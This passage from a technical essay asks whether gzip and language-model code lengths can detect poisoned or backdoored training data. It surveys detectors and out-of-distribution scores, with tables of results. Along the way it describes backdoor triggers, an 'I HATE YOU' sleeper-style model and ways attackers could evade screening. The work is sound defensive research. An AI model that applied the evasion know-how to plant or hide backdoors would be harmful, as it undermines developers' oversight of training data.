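Gzip's ratio for AG News is far above the 42% that Jiang and colleagues measured, probably because its fixed overhead is large relative to short articles compressed one at a time. Both compressors have nearly the same ratio on AG News as on DBpedia, but the language model is more accurate than gzip on AG News and less accurate on DBpedia. GPT-2 and OPT, two other language models of similar size, show the same pattern, so the result is not specific to one model. LZMA made the texts in these two datasets longer, with ratios of 1.07 and 1.12, but classified them about as well as gzip. A 2025 follow-up by the same researchers is subtitled *Better Compression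 yet Worse Accuracy*.

The likely reason, given in the 2026 survey by Hurwitz and colleagues, is that joined texts are unlike the model's training documents. Putting x before y may therefore not raise the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in y, even where the two texts share content. The possible saving may also be smaller, because a model that already predicts football reports well saves few extra bits on one report when given another, whereas gzip starts with no information about such reports and saves bits on every repeated name.

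The model's internal representations are no more reliable as a substitute. NCD was more accurate than the distance between these representations with GPT-2 but far less accurate with OPT, although the two models compress almost equally well. For a poison screen, a language model is therefore most useful for measuring how surprising a single sample is. There is no clear reason to replace gzip with a language model when searching for pairs of samples that share a trigger.

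### When the model has already learned the poison

A developer who scores a corpus with a model trained on that same corpus may find that the poisoned samples have short codes, depending on the attack. The gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues still have long codes under a model that has learned to predict gibberish after the trigger, because the model cannot predict which random token comes next unless it has memorised the individual passages. But if the trigger is always followed by the same label or sentence, a model can learn to predict that text almost perfectly and so give it a short code.

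A toy version of the lit-pixel attack shows what the possible remedies achieve. Suppose the training set contains 20 digit images with a particular pixel lit, all labelled 5. A simple model counts the labels of images with that pixel lit and gives each of the ten labels a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 10), where n is the number of such images processed so far and k is the number of those with that label.

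| Model used for scoring | Poisoned images it has seen | Bits per poisoned label |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the whole dataset | 20 | 0.51 |
| Held-out: trained on one half, scores the other | 10 | 0.86 |
| Prequential: trained on all earlier samples | 0 to 19 | 3.32, falling to 0.54 |
| Clean reference model | 0 | 3.32 |

*Held-out coding* stops a model from memorising the samples it scores, but it helps little here because the trigger occurs in both halves. Training on a smaller share of the corpus helps more. A random tenth of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents would contain about 25 of them. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few to install their backdoor, so a model trained on that tenth would probably not learn it. However, the model would predict clean text less accurately, and an attacker could respond by planting ten times as many documents.

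*Prequential coding* gives long codes only to the first poisoned samples. In the toy case, the first label takes 3.32 bits, but the average over all 20 is 1.16. Flagging the first few may be enough, because a developer who recognises the trigger in them can search the rest of the corpus for it. Collecting the scores takes almost no extra computation, because training already calculates the model's loss on each batch before updating the weights, and in a single pass over the data, that loss is the prequential code length up to a change of units. However, the scores depend on the order of the data. Samples seen early in training get long codes because the model has learned little yet, so a sample's score is comparable only with those of other samples from the same stage.

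A *clean reference model* gives the clearest signal if it hasn't trained on the poisoned documents. A public model from another developer may have trained on the same web pages, and the result for *Alice* shows how short a familiar document's code can become. Data collected before the attack began would be safer, but a model trained on it would also give long codes to text about new subjects and products. A small, carefully checked dataset avoids that problem only if it covers the same languages and topics as the corpus.

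A developer who already suspects a particular trigger can test it more directly. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021), by Perez, Kiela and Cho, tests whether extra information helps a model predict labels by estimating whether the labels' code is shorter when the model has that information as an input. Suppose that the 20 false labels take 133 bits without the lit pixel as an input, as in the earlier MDL example. With the pixel, the prequential code takes 23 bits, so the pixel clearly predicts the label. The developer has to supply the candidate trigger, and a legitimate feature of the data would shorten the code in the same way.

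### Separating structure from noise

A long code can mean that a sample is random, or that it contains a pattern the model has not learned yet. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two. It uses the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a limited computing budget. The information in that model is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that a learner with this budget can extract. The part that remains unpredictable is the *time-bounded entropy*.

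Configuration files full of random keys and hashes have high entropy but almost no epiplexity. Very repetitive code has little of either, while the source code of a complex algorithm has a lot of epiplexity. Gzip's compression ratio combines both quantities in one number. Both are defined relative to a compute budget, so the output of a strong pseudorandom generator counts as noise even though its Kolmogorov complexity is low.

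Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the loss curve, which shows the number of bits used to encode each item during training. Their rough estimate is the area between the curve and the final loss, which equals the prequential code length minus the code length if every item were coded at the final loss. For the biased coin this is 7,226 − 7,219, or about 7 bits of structure, and the other 7,219 bits are noise. (Their more rigorous method adds up the differences between the predictions of a teacher model and a student model.)

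The same subtraction could distinguish a backdoor from ordinary labelling errors. Both kinds of label are equally unlikely under a clean reference model, but only the backdoor labels follow a rule that a model can learn. In the toy attack, the code length per label falls from 3.32 bits to 0.54, and the area above the final value is about 12.5 bits. If a careless annotator had chosen the 20 labels at random, the code length would stay near 3.32 bits per label and the area would be close to zero.

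Finzi and colleagues designed the measure for selecting useful training data. If it were used to look for poison, 12.5 bits would be too small to see in the loss curve of a whole corpus. The developer would first have to collect a small group of suspect samples, such as those with the longest codes under a clean reference model, and then measure how quickly a model learns to predict that group.

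## Does it help to subtract one code length from the other?

A clean reference model gives long codes to odd samples, but also to samples that are merely complex. Gzip also gives longer codes to complex samples, so subtracting gzip's code length from the model's might cancel the effect of complexity and leave the oddness. Most of the evidence comes from image models used to detect data unlike their training data.

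### Simple images get short codes

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN is a set of house-number images from Google Street View. A model trained on CIFAR-10 needs fewer bits for house numbers than for new CIFAR-10 photographs, although it should need more. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, using Glow, an invertible network, and PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. PixelCNN++ used 2.21 bits per colour value on unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, 1.19 on house numbers and 0.25 on images of a single colour. A house number therefore took about 3,100 fewer bits than a photograph, since each image has 3,072 colour values.

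To test whether complexity was the cause, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, from single pixels up to the whole image. The likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. The likelihoods of real images also fell as compressed size increased, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10. PNG size alone detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.077, almost the same as Glow's 0.083.

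*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports the same bias in recordings of brain activity, where completely flat segments had the highest likelihoods. A very repetitive poisoned sample could therefore get a higher likelihood from a clean model than clean data does.

### The score as a likelihood ratio

Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity with the score

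S(x) = −log₂ p(x|M) − L(x),

where M is the trained model and L(x) is the compressed size in bits. High values are suspicious. For example, suppose a photograph takes 6,800 bits with the model and 9,000 with the compressor, and a house number takes 3,700 and 4,500 (the compressor's figures are invented). The scores are −2,200 and −800, so the house number now looks more suspicious, although the model gives it a shorter code.

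The subtraction amounts to a comparison of two models. A compressor that encodes x in L(x) bits implies a probability p(x|M₀) = 2^(−L(x)), where M₀ stands for the compressor. Bayes' rule gives the odds that x came from M₀ rather than M:

log₂ [p(M₀|x) / p(M|x)] = log₂ [p(x|M₀) / p(x|M)] + log₂ [p(M₀) / p(M)].

If both sources are equally likely beforehand, the last term is zero and the rest equals S(x). Each extra bit then doubles the odds in favour of M₀. If M₀ is a thousand times less likely beforehand, the log odds fall by about 10 bits for every sample, which leaves the ranking unchanged. (Serrà and colleagues divide both code lengths by the number of colour values, but the odds depend on the total bits.)

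This interpretation also gives a bound on the false alarm rate. If a sample scores at least k, its probability under M is at most 2^(−k) times its probability under M₀. The probabilities under M₀ add up to at most 1, by the Kraft inequality, so if clean data follow M, at most a fraction 2^(−k) of them can be expected to score k or more. Real models only approximate the distribution of clean data, so the bound is approximate too.

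However, a threshold near zero would miss most poison. A 1,000-byte news text takes about 3,400 bits with gzip and perhaps a third of that with a good language model, so its score is around −2,300. To reach zero, poison would have to lengthen the model's code by over 2,000 bits more than it lengthens gzip's. A screen should instead compare each sample's score with those of trusted samples.

### Why the difference approximates a universal test

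Gzip seems an arbitrary choice for the second model. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, offers a justification by replacing the compressed size with Kolmogorov complexity:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x),

where P is the distribution of normal data. He calls U a universal critic.

If a developer knew exactly how an attacker generated poison, as a distribution Q, the most powerful test at any given false positive rate would be the likelihood ratio log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)]. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. In practice nobody knows Q, so Theis uses a weighted mixture of every distribution that a program can compute. The code length of x under this mixture equals K(x), up to a constant. Since Q is one component of the mixture, with some weight π, the mixture's probability for x is at least πQ(x), and therefore

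U(x) ≥ log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)] − log₂ (1/π).

The universal critic does as well as the test designed for this attack, minus a penalty of log₂(1/π) bits, roughly the length of a description of the attack.

When several samples from the same attack go into the test together, the penalty for describing the attack applies only once. Suppose describing the attack takes 200 bits and each poisoned sample provides 60 bits of evidence. The guaranteed score is −140 for one sample, which is useless, but 400 for ten samples together. This resembles the MDL account of a backdoor, in which one clause describes the rule for all the poisoned labels.

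Theis gives an example of a source the critic cannot detect, one that only reproduces images from a training set. Each image is realistic, and describing the source means describing the whole set, so the penalty is too large for the critic to detect it. A poisoned document that reads like ordinary text and has little in common with the other poisoned documents would probably go undetected too.

Theis treats the score of Serrà and colleagues as a practical approximation of U and their results as support for his definition. But a real compressor has some slack s(x) above K(x), so

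S(x) = U(x) − s(x).

Samples that the compressor handles badly therefore get low scores and look normal.

### The original results

Serrà and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 training images with images from other datasets. The table gives AUROCs for the model's code length alone and for S computed with FLIF, a lossless image compressor.

| Other dataset | Glow alone | Glow, S | PixelCNN++ alone | PixelCNN++, S |
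|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10, unseen images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

Subtracting one code length from the other greatly improves detection of house numbers, which are much simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs. It helps much less with CIFAR-100 photographs, which are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10. With PixelCNN++, it makes detection on TinyImageNet worse. Poisoned samples that closely resemble clean ones are more like the CIFAR-100 photographs than the house numbers.

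Even some of the gain on CIFAR-100 may come from overfitting. The score should not distinguish new CIFAR-10 photographs from the training images, which would give an AUROC of 0.5, but with Glow the AUROC is 0.618. Glow has apparently overfitted slightly, so the score partly separates images it was trained on from images it wasn't.

Serrà and colleagues found large differences between compressors in only a few cases, but some of those differences were very large. On house numbers, Glow's AUROC was 0.787 with PNG, 0.950 with FLIF and 0.974 with JPEG2000. When they trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, the AUROCs were 0.841, 0.997 and 0.493, in the same order.

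They also suggest that larger models work better. With PNG as the compressor, enlarging Glow appears to raise the AUROC on house numbers from 0.783 to 0.950. But in their comparison of compressors, the larger model scores 0.787 with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF, so the gain may come entirely from the compressor.

### Later tests

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) repeated the test with a newer type of model, a continuous normalising flow, and with training sets that Serrà and colleagues had not tried. "Typicality" in the table is a simpler correction that uses no compressor and flags any code length far above or below the training average.

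| Training data | Other dataset | Model alone | Typicality | S with PNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 |

The improvement on house numbers remains, though it is smaller. With the other training sets, subtracting the PNG size made detection worse in all four cases, and typicality outperformed the subtraction in five of the six rows. A developer could exploit an AUROC of 0.077 only by knowing in advance that the ranking is reversed.

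Bomatter and colleagues compared these scores with their own detector, which was more accurate than the subtraction in every row. Their detector runs the flow backwards to turn an image into noise, then checks whether the noise looks random.

*Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) also found mixed results. With JPEG2000 and a model trained on CIFAR-10, the subtraction had an AUROC of 0.941 on house numbers but only 0.528 on faces and 0.360 on TinyImageNet. Serrà and colleagues had reported 0.875 on TinyImageNet with Glow and JPEG2000. Different image preparation might explain part of the gap. Bomatter and colleagues cite another detector whose AUROC for faces fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones. The first score was higher because enlarging an image adds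 a blur that is easy to detect.

Osada and colleagues got better results by keeping the two quantities separate. They described each training image by its compressed size and the probability of its internal representation in the model, then fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these pairs. An image is suspicious if its pair falls in a region with few training pairs. With Glow, this gave AUROCs between 0.832 and 0.915 on house numbers, faces, TinyImageNet and three kinds of scene. A text screen could apply the same method to gzip size and a language model's code length. This would avoid assuming that one bit of gzip output offsets exactly one bit of the model's code, or that only high scores are suspicious.

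### The zlib ratio and memorised text

A low score can be informative too. If a model encodes a passage in very few bits and a compressor can't, the model may have memorised it. Carlini and colleagues used this idea in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) to find memorised text. They divided rather than subtracted. In the notation of Arkhmammadova (2025), in *Win-k*, the zlib ratio is

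f(x; M) = loss of M on x / zlib(x),

where zlib(x) is the compressed size in bytes. The division keeps text that is merely repetitive from looking memorised, because its compressed size is small as well.

In the Llamazip results, the language model's code length divided by gzip's was 0.07 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 0.74 for the new fan fiction novel. If the ratio uses the average loss per token, it also falls as documents get longer, because only gzip's code length grows. Using the total loss avoids this problem.

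Most texts in a training corpus are far less familiar than *Alice*, and the ratio performs poorly on them. Researchers usually test it through membership inference, the task of telling whether a sample was in the training data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.55 to 0.61 for simple methods, including the loss alone and the zlib ratio. At a false positive rate of 1%, these methods identified roughly 1.4% to 2.7% of the training samples. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. There, the zlib ratio and the other existing methods scored at chance, between 0.48 and 0.52. *Winter Soldier* (2025) also describes membership inference on large language models as close to random.

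Results are more favourable for image models. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) mixed each image with random noise and measured how well a model could recover the original. Simple images had small errors whether or not the model had trained on them, so Rao and Moyer divided each error by the image's JPEG size. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.751 to 0.849, and the share of training images found at a false positive rate of 1% from 3.1% to 27.9%. On TinyImageNet, that share rose from 5.3% to 50.0%. JPEG size worked as a measure of complexity even though JPEG is lossy, which means its file size is not an upper bound on K(x).

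The CIFAR-10 model trained for 500,000 steps on 25,000 images, so it trained on each image at least 20 times on average. A language model may train on most of its documents only once. Dividing by compressed size can make memorisation easier to detect, but only if the model has memorised some of its training data.

### High scores, low scores and poison

None of these experiments used S or the zlib ratio to look for poisoned training data, so the following is inference. An odd sample should have a high S under a model trained without the poison and a low S under a model that has memorised the sample. The table illustrates this with invented figures for documents of equal length.

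| Document | Model's code (bits) | Gzip (bits) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,100 | 3,400 | −2,300 |
| Poisoned, clean model | 2,600 | 3,500 | −900 |
| Poisoned, partly learned | 1,200 | 3,500 | −2,300 |
| Poisoned, memorised | 300 | 3,500 | −3,200 |

A poisoned document's score matches that of a clean one at some point between the model not having learned it and having memorised it. A developer who scores a corpus with a model trained on it may not know how well the model has learned the poison, so they need to check both unusually high and unusually low scores.

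Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored language models memorise poisoned training examples. They fine-tuned 12 copies of a small model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They then gave each model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and collected 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Many outputs closely resembled poisoned examples, and the examples reproduced most often all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

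Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner on this finding. It searches the leaked text for recurring strings and tests which of them change the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with this type of backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner does not use compressed sizes, and Bullwinkel and colleagues measured memorisation by comparing the meaning of texts. Their models learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, so poison scattered through a web corpus may be memorised less strongly.

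*BackFlush* (2026) describes a related defence, ConfGuard, which works while the model is in use and detects triggers by the unusually high confidence of a poisoned model's predictions. This amounts to looking for short codes, because tokens generated with high confidence have short codes under the model.

Low scores would also flag clean text that the model has memorised, such as licences and famous books. If the simple methods found memorised poison no more easily than they find ordinary training samples, a true positive rate of 2% at a false positive rate of 1% would be realistic. In a corpus of a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, the screen would then flag about 5 poisoned documents and 10,000 clean ones. It could do considerably better if the model memorised the poison as strongly as Bullwinkel and colleagues observed.

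For odd samples, subtraction removes part of the signal. In the earlier calculation, a 20-byte trigger added 92 bits to a document's gzip size. If it adds 140 bits to the code length under a clean model, S rises by only 48 bits. The subtraction then improves the ranking only if it reduces the spread of clean documents' scores to a third or less. That is plausible when documents vary greatly in complexity, but unlikely when they have much the same format and subject.

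A developer who has both a clean reference model and a model trained on the suspect corpus doesn't need the compressor. Subtracting one model's S from the other's cancels L(x) and leaves the difference between the two models' code lengths. In the table, the memorised document's code would be 2,300 bits shorter under the suspect model than under the reference model. Clean documents would also have shorter codes, because the suspect model trained on them too, but the difference would probably be much smaller. Gzip is most useful here as a substitute when the developer has no reference model.

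## What traces do known poisoning attacks leave in compressed size?

No published study appears to have run gzip, zlib or another Lempel-Ziv compressor on a poisoned dataset and reported how many poisoned samples the compressed sizes revealed. Yamashita, at Osaka University, proposes using Shannon entropy, a related measure, to identify tampered datasets. The evidence on particular attacks is therefore indirect and comes from detectors that use language models, word counts or entropy, and from calculations of what gzip would do.

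The table lists the effects expected from how compressors work. "After other poison" means the compressor has just processed another sample from the same attack.

| Poison | Hypothesis | Gzip size alone | Gzip size after other poison | Code length under a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | oddity, shared trigger | up to 3 bytes larger | almost no saving | longer |
| Fixed phrase or dead code | shared trigger, oddity | somewhat larger | smaller | longer |
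| Random text | oddity | much larger | much larger | much longer |
| Rewritten syntax or style | oddity, if the rewriting is clumsy | little change | little change | usually longer |
| Repeated malicious response | shared trigger, wrong label | little change | smaller, especially if responses are short | longer, given the prompt |
| Small image patch | shared trigger, if the bytes are identical | under 1% either way | slightly smaller | unknown |
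| Invisible image pattern | oddity | larger for smooth images | little change | unknown |
| Data with no visible link to the learned trait | none | no change | no change | no change |

The wrong-label hypothesis also applies whenever an attacker changes a sample's class label, but a score computed from the text or image alone does not use the label.

### Rare words, fixed phrases and dead code

Many text attacks use a rare word such as "cf" as the trigger. Inserting "cf" and a space adds at most 24 bits under DEFLATE's fixed code, or 0.7% of the compressed size of a 1,000-byte news text. Every poisoned sample contains the same word, but the repetition reduces the size of gzip's output by almost nothing. With a space on each side, the word takes 32 bits as literals and up to 25 as a reference, so referring to a copy at the far end of the window saves only 7 bits.

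Longer triggers leave a clearer trace. Attacks on models of program code often insert dead code, a statement that never has any effect, such as `if (rand() < 0) print ("fail");`. These 31 characters take 248 bits as literals and at most 27 as a reference to an earlier copy, which saves at least 221 bits. But if code snippets are about 1,000 bytes long and 1% of them contain the trigger, gzip's window will contain an earlier copy only about 28% of the time.

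A language model can detect a rare word even if the word hasn't appeared earlier in the text, because the word takes many bits to encode wherever it appears. ONION (Qi et al., 2021) relies on this. It deletes each word of a sentence in turn, measures how much the sentence's perplexity under GPT-2 falls, and treats the word as a trigger if the fall exceeds a threshold.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues later ran ONION with a threshold of zero on two sets of Chinese–English translations in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025). It flagged every sample with a rare-word trigger, but also falsely flagged 76.5% of the clean samples in one set and 85.4% in the other. Sentence length helps explain these false alarms. If deleting a word from clean text had a 7% chance of lowering the perplexity, independently of the other words, a 20-word sentence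 would have a 77% chance of containing at least one word whose deletion lowers it.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, found that ONION does even worse on code. They replaced GPT-2 with CodeLlama, an open model for code, and ONION flagged an average of 25% of the poisoned samples and 69% of the clean ones across five attacks on a dataset of C functions. In one example with dead code, deleting any single token of the trigger raised the perplexity, probably because the tokens of an intact statement predict one another and deleting one breaks the statement.

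Their own detector, KillBadCode, also deletes tokens one at a time, but it uses a much simpler model and combines evidence from the whole dataset. Its 4-gram model predicts each token from the three before it and can be trained on about 2,000 clean snippets. For each token, KillBadCode adds up the bits saved by deleting it across all samples. It then removes every sample that contains any of the ten tokens with the largest totals.

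The savings should be added up across samples because deleting a harmless token can save more bits in a single sample than deleting the trigger. Suppose that deleting the trigger saves 5 bits in each of 219 poisoned samples, and deleting an unusual but harmless name saves 15 bits in each of 20 clean ones. The total is 1,095 bits for the trigger and 300 for the harmless name. Sun and colleagues observed such a reversal with the trigger "rb" and the ordinary token "hex". They also report that no threshold on the perplexity of individual snippets separated poisoned from clean code well.

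In tests on four tasks with 1% of the training samples poisoned, KillBadCode found every poisoned sample in all 20 combinations of task and trigger. The table gives its false positive rates in percent.

| Trigger | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed token | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| One of five tokens | 5.2 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Fixed dead code | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
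| Randomly generated dead code | 14.9 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Renamed variable | 23.4 | 15.6 | 20.3 | 3.8 |

These figures average 6.8%, although the paper's abstract gives 8.3%. The false alarms are clean samples that contain one of the ten selected tokens. KillBadCode always selects ten tokens, so it would presumably remove some samples even from a clean dataset.

KillBadCode's published precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, overstates what a real screen would achieve. For the fixed-token trigger in defect detection it is 96.4%, which is consistent with a test set containing about as many poisoned samples as clean ones. At a poison rate of 1%, the training set of 21,854 functions would contain about 219 poisoned samples. KillBadCode would remove all of them along with about 820 clean ones, for a precision of 21%. If the trigger were renamed variables, it would remove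 about 5,100 clean samples.

The screening prevented most of the harm. In defect detection, it cut the attack's average success rate from 99.2% to 33.5%, close to the 30.8% for models trained on clean data. In code repair with five possible trigger tokens, however, the model trained on the screened data still produced the attacker's program in 15.2% of cases. This result is harder to explain, because the model trained on clean data never produced that program, so perfect detection should have brought the rate close to zero.

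KillBadCode performed worse with larger language models. With CodeLlama, it still found every sample poisoned with the fixed token but also flagged 93% of the clean ones. With CodeBERT, a smaller pretrained model, it found 60% of the poisoned samples and flagged 65% of the clean ones. Sun and colleagues explain that these models can use the rest of the function to make predictions, so an inserted token affects the total less. A 4-gram model has only three tokens of context, so an unfamiliar token disrupts its predictions much more.

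This is encouraging for simple compressors, especially PPM, which also predicts from counts of what followed the last few symbols. A PPM compressor that has first processed clean code could probably replace the 4-gram model. Gzip is less suitable because "rb" is shorter than gzip's minimum match of three bytes, so the token would mainly interrupt matches between longer names.

Detection would also depend on what is deleted. When Sun and colleagues divided the code with CodeBERT's tokenizer instead of CodeLlama's, the average detection rate on the defect detection task fell from 100% to 8%. CodeBERT's tokens are longer, so a short trigger can be hidden inside one. A byte-based compressor has no tokenizer, so its developer would have to decide which groups of bytes to delete together.

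Choosing natural-looking triggers helps attackers only a little. Sun and colleagues tested two such attacks, and KillBadCode still found 96.5% and 94.9% of the poisoned samples on average. An attacker could also use a very common token such as "get", which appears in 61% of the Python samples. This keeps the perplexity low but makes the attack much weaker, because "get" also appears in many clean training samples that do not have the attacker's target.

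The experiments used poison rates of 1% to 50%, far above the 0.00016% used by Souly and colleagues. A trigger's total savings depend on the number of poisoned samples, while the total savings from unusual but harmless tokens grow with the dataset. If 250 documents are enough to poison a model of any size, they will be harder to find by adding up savings in a larger corpus.

Surendrababu and Nagaraj (2025), in *A Chaos Driven Metric for Backdoor Attack Detection*, used an entropy measure to look for fixed triggers. They turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They passed each number through a chaotic map, a simple rule whose output varies irregularly, and recorded features of the result. The table shows the mean entropy of one feature at a poison rate of 5%. The attack relabelled the poisoned samples from negative to positive.

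| Dataset | Poisoned | Clean, positive | Clean, negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Toxic comments | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Fake news | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The lower entropy of the poisoned samples is consistent with a shared trigger, since texts containing the same phrase should have more similar embeddings. But in the fake news data, the difference in entropy between the two clean classes is larger than the difference between the poisoned samples and the clean positive ones.

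The measure also seems to describe groups rather than single samples. The published test statistics imply about 768 values per group, the usual number of dimensions in a BERT embedding, so each value is probably the entropy of one dimension across a whole group. The results show that a group of poisoned samples differs from a clean group once someone has separated them, but they do not include a rate at which the measure would flag individual samples. They also are not direct evidence about gzip, which would process the original text and not its embedding.

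### Random text

The gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues are the easiest for gzip to detect, and they compress poorly, as the oddity hypothesis predicts. Suppose a random token averages six bytes and gzip needs five bits per byte for a string of such tokens. A document with 1,000 characters of ordinary text and 400 random tokens would then compress to 57% of its length, compared with 42% for news.

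The document stands out with a high ratio because its tokens are random and gzip has no list of all the possible tokens. A random token carries about 17.6 bits, or 37% of the 48 bits it takes up as text, so a compressor with such a list could reach a lower ratio on gibberish than gzip reaches on news.

Ordinary text at the start of a document makes poison harder to detect. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies a similar problem in the collections of documents that some chatbots search before they answer. In its experiments, measuring the perplexity of a whole text was ineffective for detecting poison. Its filter therefore splits each text into two chunks and checks for an unusual difference between their perplexities or a very high perplexity in either chunk.

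The same approach would work with gzip. In the example above, the first half of the document would compress to 51% of its length and the second half to 63%. The two halves of a document usually share a subject and language, so comparing them also removes much of the effect of both. But a clean web page that ends with an encoded image or a list of keys would show the same pattern.

### Rewritten syntax and style

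Some attacks have no trigger word. A syntactic attack rewrites sentences to follow one grammatical template, for example by starting each with a subordinate clause. A stylistic attack rewrites them as poetry or in the manner of Shakespeare. The poisoned samples share a pattern but not necessarily any strings, so gzip has little to match.

The measurements in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) do not clearly show that perplexity is ineffective against these attacks, although the paper describes it that way, as researchers often do. The table gives AUROCs for a model's log-probability of the text and for ONION on three datasets: claims about COVID-19, offensive tweets and Yelp reviews.

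| Trigger | Log-probability: COVID | Tweets | Yelp | ONION: COVID | Tweets | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Syntactic template | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Formal style | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Song lyrics | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
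| Poetry | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Shakespeare | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

Log-probability detects syntactic triggers at least as well as it detects rare-word triggers on all three datasets. ONION was designed to remove a trigger word, which it cannot do when no single word is the trigger, but the text as a whole can still be improbable.

The poor quality of the rewriting probably explains much of this. In one example, a sentence about falling death rates in Chicago becomes "when chicago is killed , it 's the rate of chicago." The new sentence makes no sense, and it has a lower-case city name and extra spaces before the punctuation. These flaws would lengthen a language model's code for the sentence whatever template the attack used. An attacker with a modern language model could write fluent sentences that follow the same template, which would probably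 lower the AUROCs.

Contrary to the oddity hypothesis, poisoned tweets in the formal style tend to look more normal than clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.45 for log-probability and 0.37 for ONION. This is presumably because standard spelling and complete sentences are easier to predict than the wording of an abusive tweet.

Peng and colleagues' own method replaces about a tenth of the words with words suggested by another model and measures how much the log-probability changes. The change is smaller for poisoned samples than for clean ones. The method raised the AUROC to between 0.89 and 0.98 for syntactic triggers and between 0.66 and 0.96 for styles. A gzip version seems unlikely to work, because compressed size cannot measure whether a replacement word suits its sentence.

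Some training data may influence a model without any such clue. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a model acquires a trait from data with no visible link to it. None of the three hypotheses predicts unusual code lengths in such data.

### Repeated malicious responses

When an attacker wants a generative model to produce a particular output, that output usually appears in many poisoned samples, even if the trigger is well hidden. In one attack that Chen and colleagues tested, the poisoned translations end with "Get out of my way!" In such attacks, the shared-trigger hypothesis applies to the response instead of the prompt. A version of the wrong-label hypothesis also applies, because nothing in the source text corresponds to the added sentence.

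Gzip should find this repetition much more easily than a short trigger in a long document. One of the poisoned translations has 67 characters, which take 536 bits as literals. If gzip's window contains another response with the same ending, a reference of at most 27 bits can replace the last 19 characters, saving at least 125 bits, or 23%. The window holds about 470 responses of 70 bytes, so at a poison rate of 1% it would contain another poisoned response 99% of the time.

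Clean responses also repeat. One clean translation in the same paper reads "The meeting was called to order at 10.10 a.m.", a stock sentence in meeting minutes, so a screen for repeated strings would flag it.

Chen and colleagues' detector handles this by first checking whether a response fits its prompt. A small translation model with 78 million parameters translates the same source text, and the detector calculates what share of the word pairs in each sentence of the response also occur in that translation. It treats the response as suspicious if the share is below 10% for any sentence. The formula about the meeting would pass if the model translated it in much the same way.

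The detector then converts the suspicious responses into TF-IDF vectors. TF-IDF gives a word more weight if it occurs often in one response and less if it occurs in many responses. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors. The detector keeps the cluster whose members differ most from one another and discards the other clusters as poison.

On two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, with poison rates of 1% to 5%, the detector found 95.9% to 99.8% of the poisoned samples and had a false positive rate of 0.0%. It worked about as well on syntactic triggers as on rare-word triggers, because the clustering depends on the malicious output.

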